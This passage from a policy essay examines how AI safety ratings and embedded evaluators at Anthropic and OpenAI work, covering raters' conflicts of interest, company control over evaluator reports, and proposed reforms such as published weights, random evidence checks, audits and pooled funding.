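If all indicators were weighted equally, the two indicators could not have changed the order of the top four companies, but they could have changed some letter grades, such as Google DeepMind's narrow C. Z.ai, which answered the survey, scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which did not. Z.ai is also the only company whose chief executive signed the statement. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, four to six staff members had signed, but no corporate leaders had.

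Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D for information sharing, so the reviewers do not seem to have given these indicators much weight. The survey probably matters more as a source of evidence for other domains, as Meta's rise suggests.

There is a reasonable case for counting the survey. The institute publishes the answers in full, so outsiders learn things they could not otherwise find out. Answering also risks revealing something unflattering, so without some credit a company might prefer to say nothing.

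The case for counting the statement is weaker. Signing takes almost no effort, and a signature measures agreement with the rater's campaign. The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, and anyone worried about losing control of AI would want to know where the company's leaders stand. But Z.ai's chief executive signed, and the reviewers still described the company's approach to the gravest risks as "complete passivity". A company that tested its models very carefully but thought a ban unworkable would lose credit. The institute could avoid the problem by listing endorsements beside the grades without counting them.

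Mistral based its objection to the index on its business model, telling Axios that businesses decide how to adapt and use its open-weight models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that models open to outside scrutiny limit the power of a few companies that decide in private what is safe.

Mistral has a point about one of the 37 indicators, which is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Preventing this is close to impossible once customers have downloaded the model. But if all nine indicators for current harms counted equally, full marks on this one would add at most 0.08 to Mistral's overall score of 0.33, and Mistral would still fail. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Releasing open-weight models also doesn't stop a company from publishing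 a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has published neither.

SaferAI has a different kind of conflict, because it helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes. G42 came third, and its 38% for governance was higher than OpenAI's. SaferAI's advice may simply have produced a better policy, but it may also have steered G42 towards the practices SaferAI thinks important, which are the ones it scores. Nothing indicates that SaferAI marked G42 generously, and it published its reasons for every score, so readers can compare G42's marks with other companies'. Having outsiders score that framework would still have been safer.

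The Foundation Model Transparency Index had a conflict of interest when one of its authors moved to Google, which the index scores. Two people judge each yes-or-no indicator separately, so it would be hard for one person to skew a score. But someone thinking of joining a company could influence a rating earlier, when the team chooses the indicators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for auditors who move to or from AI companies, and raters could adopt the same rule, though it would keep some experienced people out of a small field for a year or more.

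The field is so small that few of its experts are disinterested. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies, and of SaferAI, which rates them. Another contributor, Robert Trager, sits on the AI Safety Index's panel. Their organisations could gain work or influence if companies and governments took the paper's advice. That is no reason to reject the advice, but people without a stake in it should help decide how the system works.

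### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with access to a company's internal records can check what its public documents leave out. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

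Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can make the team remove certain sensitive findings.

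Other evaluators have less freedom. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits to approving new evaluators' reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) covers four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed scope.

In an earlier review for Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked under older terms and saw only the company's internal report.

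| Arrangement | Access | Can the company block publication? | Can it cut or delay a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | One internal report | Yes | It could cut any part |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No | It can cut certain sensitive information |
| Anthropic's newer evaluators | Less than METR's | Yes, it approves their reports | Yes, through its approval |
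| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | No | It can cut confidential information and ask for a delay |

Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic made no cuts to the October review and that METR changed none of its conclusions, making only small improvements after the company's comments. But an unused veto can still influence an evaluator, because the evaluator knows which findings might lead the company to use it. METR's November review is better evidence of independence, since Anthropic could not block it and METR openly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold.

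The power to make cuts still matters a great deal. For the November review, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, which is most of what an inside evaluator learns. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material, so readers know when they have to take METR's word for something, but they cannot check it.

A British House of Commons committee ran into this problem when it asked about cuts to a METR report. METR had reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because it was using AI for the research. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing information because it could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this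 "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

That reason has some merit. If the missing details would speed up every developer, publishing them could worsen the problem METR described. But a company will also be tempted to call an embarrassing detail a trade secret. Letting a legislator or regulator read the full report in confidence would reduce both risks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this in some cases.

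Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, as Reuters points out. An evaluator that wants another invitation has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once might protect secrets, but it would make this problem worse by tying each evaluator to a single company. It would also leave fewer people able to compare companies' practices.

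### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest reform is for raters to publish their weights. Readers could then recalculate the AI Safety Index without the survey or the statement, or give more weight to the domains they care about. But companies could also work out the least they would have to do to reach the next letter grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting audit criteria against gaming. Raters could publish the weights but keep the specific checks secret until the assessment is finished, much as an exam board publishes a syllabus but not the questions. Fixed weights would also stop reviewers from giving extra weight to an unexpected scandal. If the institute wants to preserve that freedom, it could at least publish the spread of reviewers' grades without their names.

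Checking evidence would do more to discourage flattering claims. For each edition, the institute could pick three claims per company at random and ask for proof, such as a dated test log or an interview with the person responsible. With nine companies, that means 27 checks, which a small staff could manage. Claims without proof would earn no credit. But the institute cannot force companies to cooperate, and some would stop answering the survey. The checks also would not address what companies leave out, unless raters treated silence on an important question as a bad answer.

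Outside auditors can look for omissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, how well it protects its secrets and who makes safety decisions. Audits would have one of four assurance levels, depending on how much the auditors had to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for frontier developers. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

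A rater could use these levels to decide how far to trust a company's claims, giving full credit only to those an auditor had confirmed at the second level or above. This would be expensive, and smaller developers might get worse grades because they could not afford it. Companies also keep changing their models, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and the paper recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change. It also suggests an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. This body would take time to set up, and it too would need protection from the companies.

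Rules about funding could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge. Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture is too big to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in AI's reputation.

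With pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose the evaluators, so companies would have less chance to shop for a friendly one. Unless the law required them to pay, those with the most to hide could refuse. Government funding would solve that problem, but officials might favour or punish particular companies, and the American government's dispute with Anthropic shows the danger is real. Raters that rely on donations have to keep their donors happy. Every rater should publish who funds it, which costs very little.

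Rotating reviewers would stop a company from cultivating the same few people for years, and would bring in some who are less worried about advanced AI than the current panel. But it would also make scores harder to compare over time, as DeepSeek's erratic results suggest. The institute could replace two of its seven reviewers each year and ask the newcomers to also grade the previous edition's evidence. Readers could then see how much of a change in scores came from the new reviewers, though the newcomers would have twice as much to read.

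Indicators tied to costly decisions would be the hardest to satisfy with statements alone. Suppose the institute added a seventh domain for whether a company had delayed a release, held back a model or given up a contract for safety, and gave Anthropic an A+ and OpenAI an F. Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66 to 2.89, a B-, while OpenAI's would fall from 2.28 to 1.95, a C-. That would give managers a much stronger reason to care about such decisions, but the A+ and F would be hard to defend, since OpenAI did pause some of its training.

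Companies could game these indicators too. A company could claim that it was delaying a release for safety when the model was not ready. An evaluator with inside access could check whether the model had been ready to ship, and whether the company had set the threshold for stopping before it saw the test results. Like a prize for costly decisions, the domain would be unfair to a careful company that had never needed to stop. Reviewers could leave the grade blank for such a company and average its other six grades, but only if someone with access to its records had confirmed that it never crossed one of its own thresholds.
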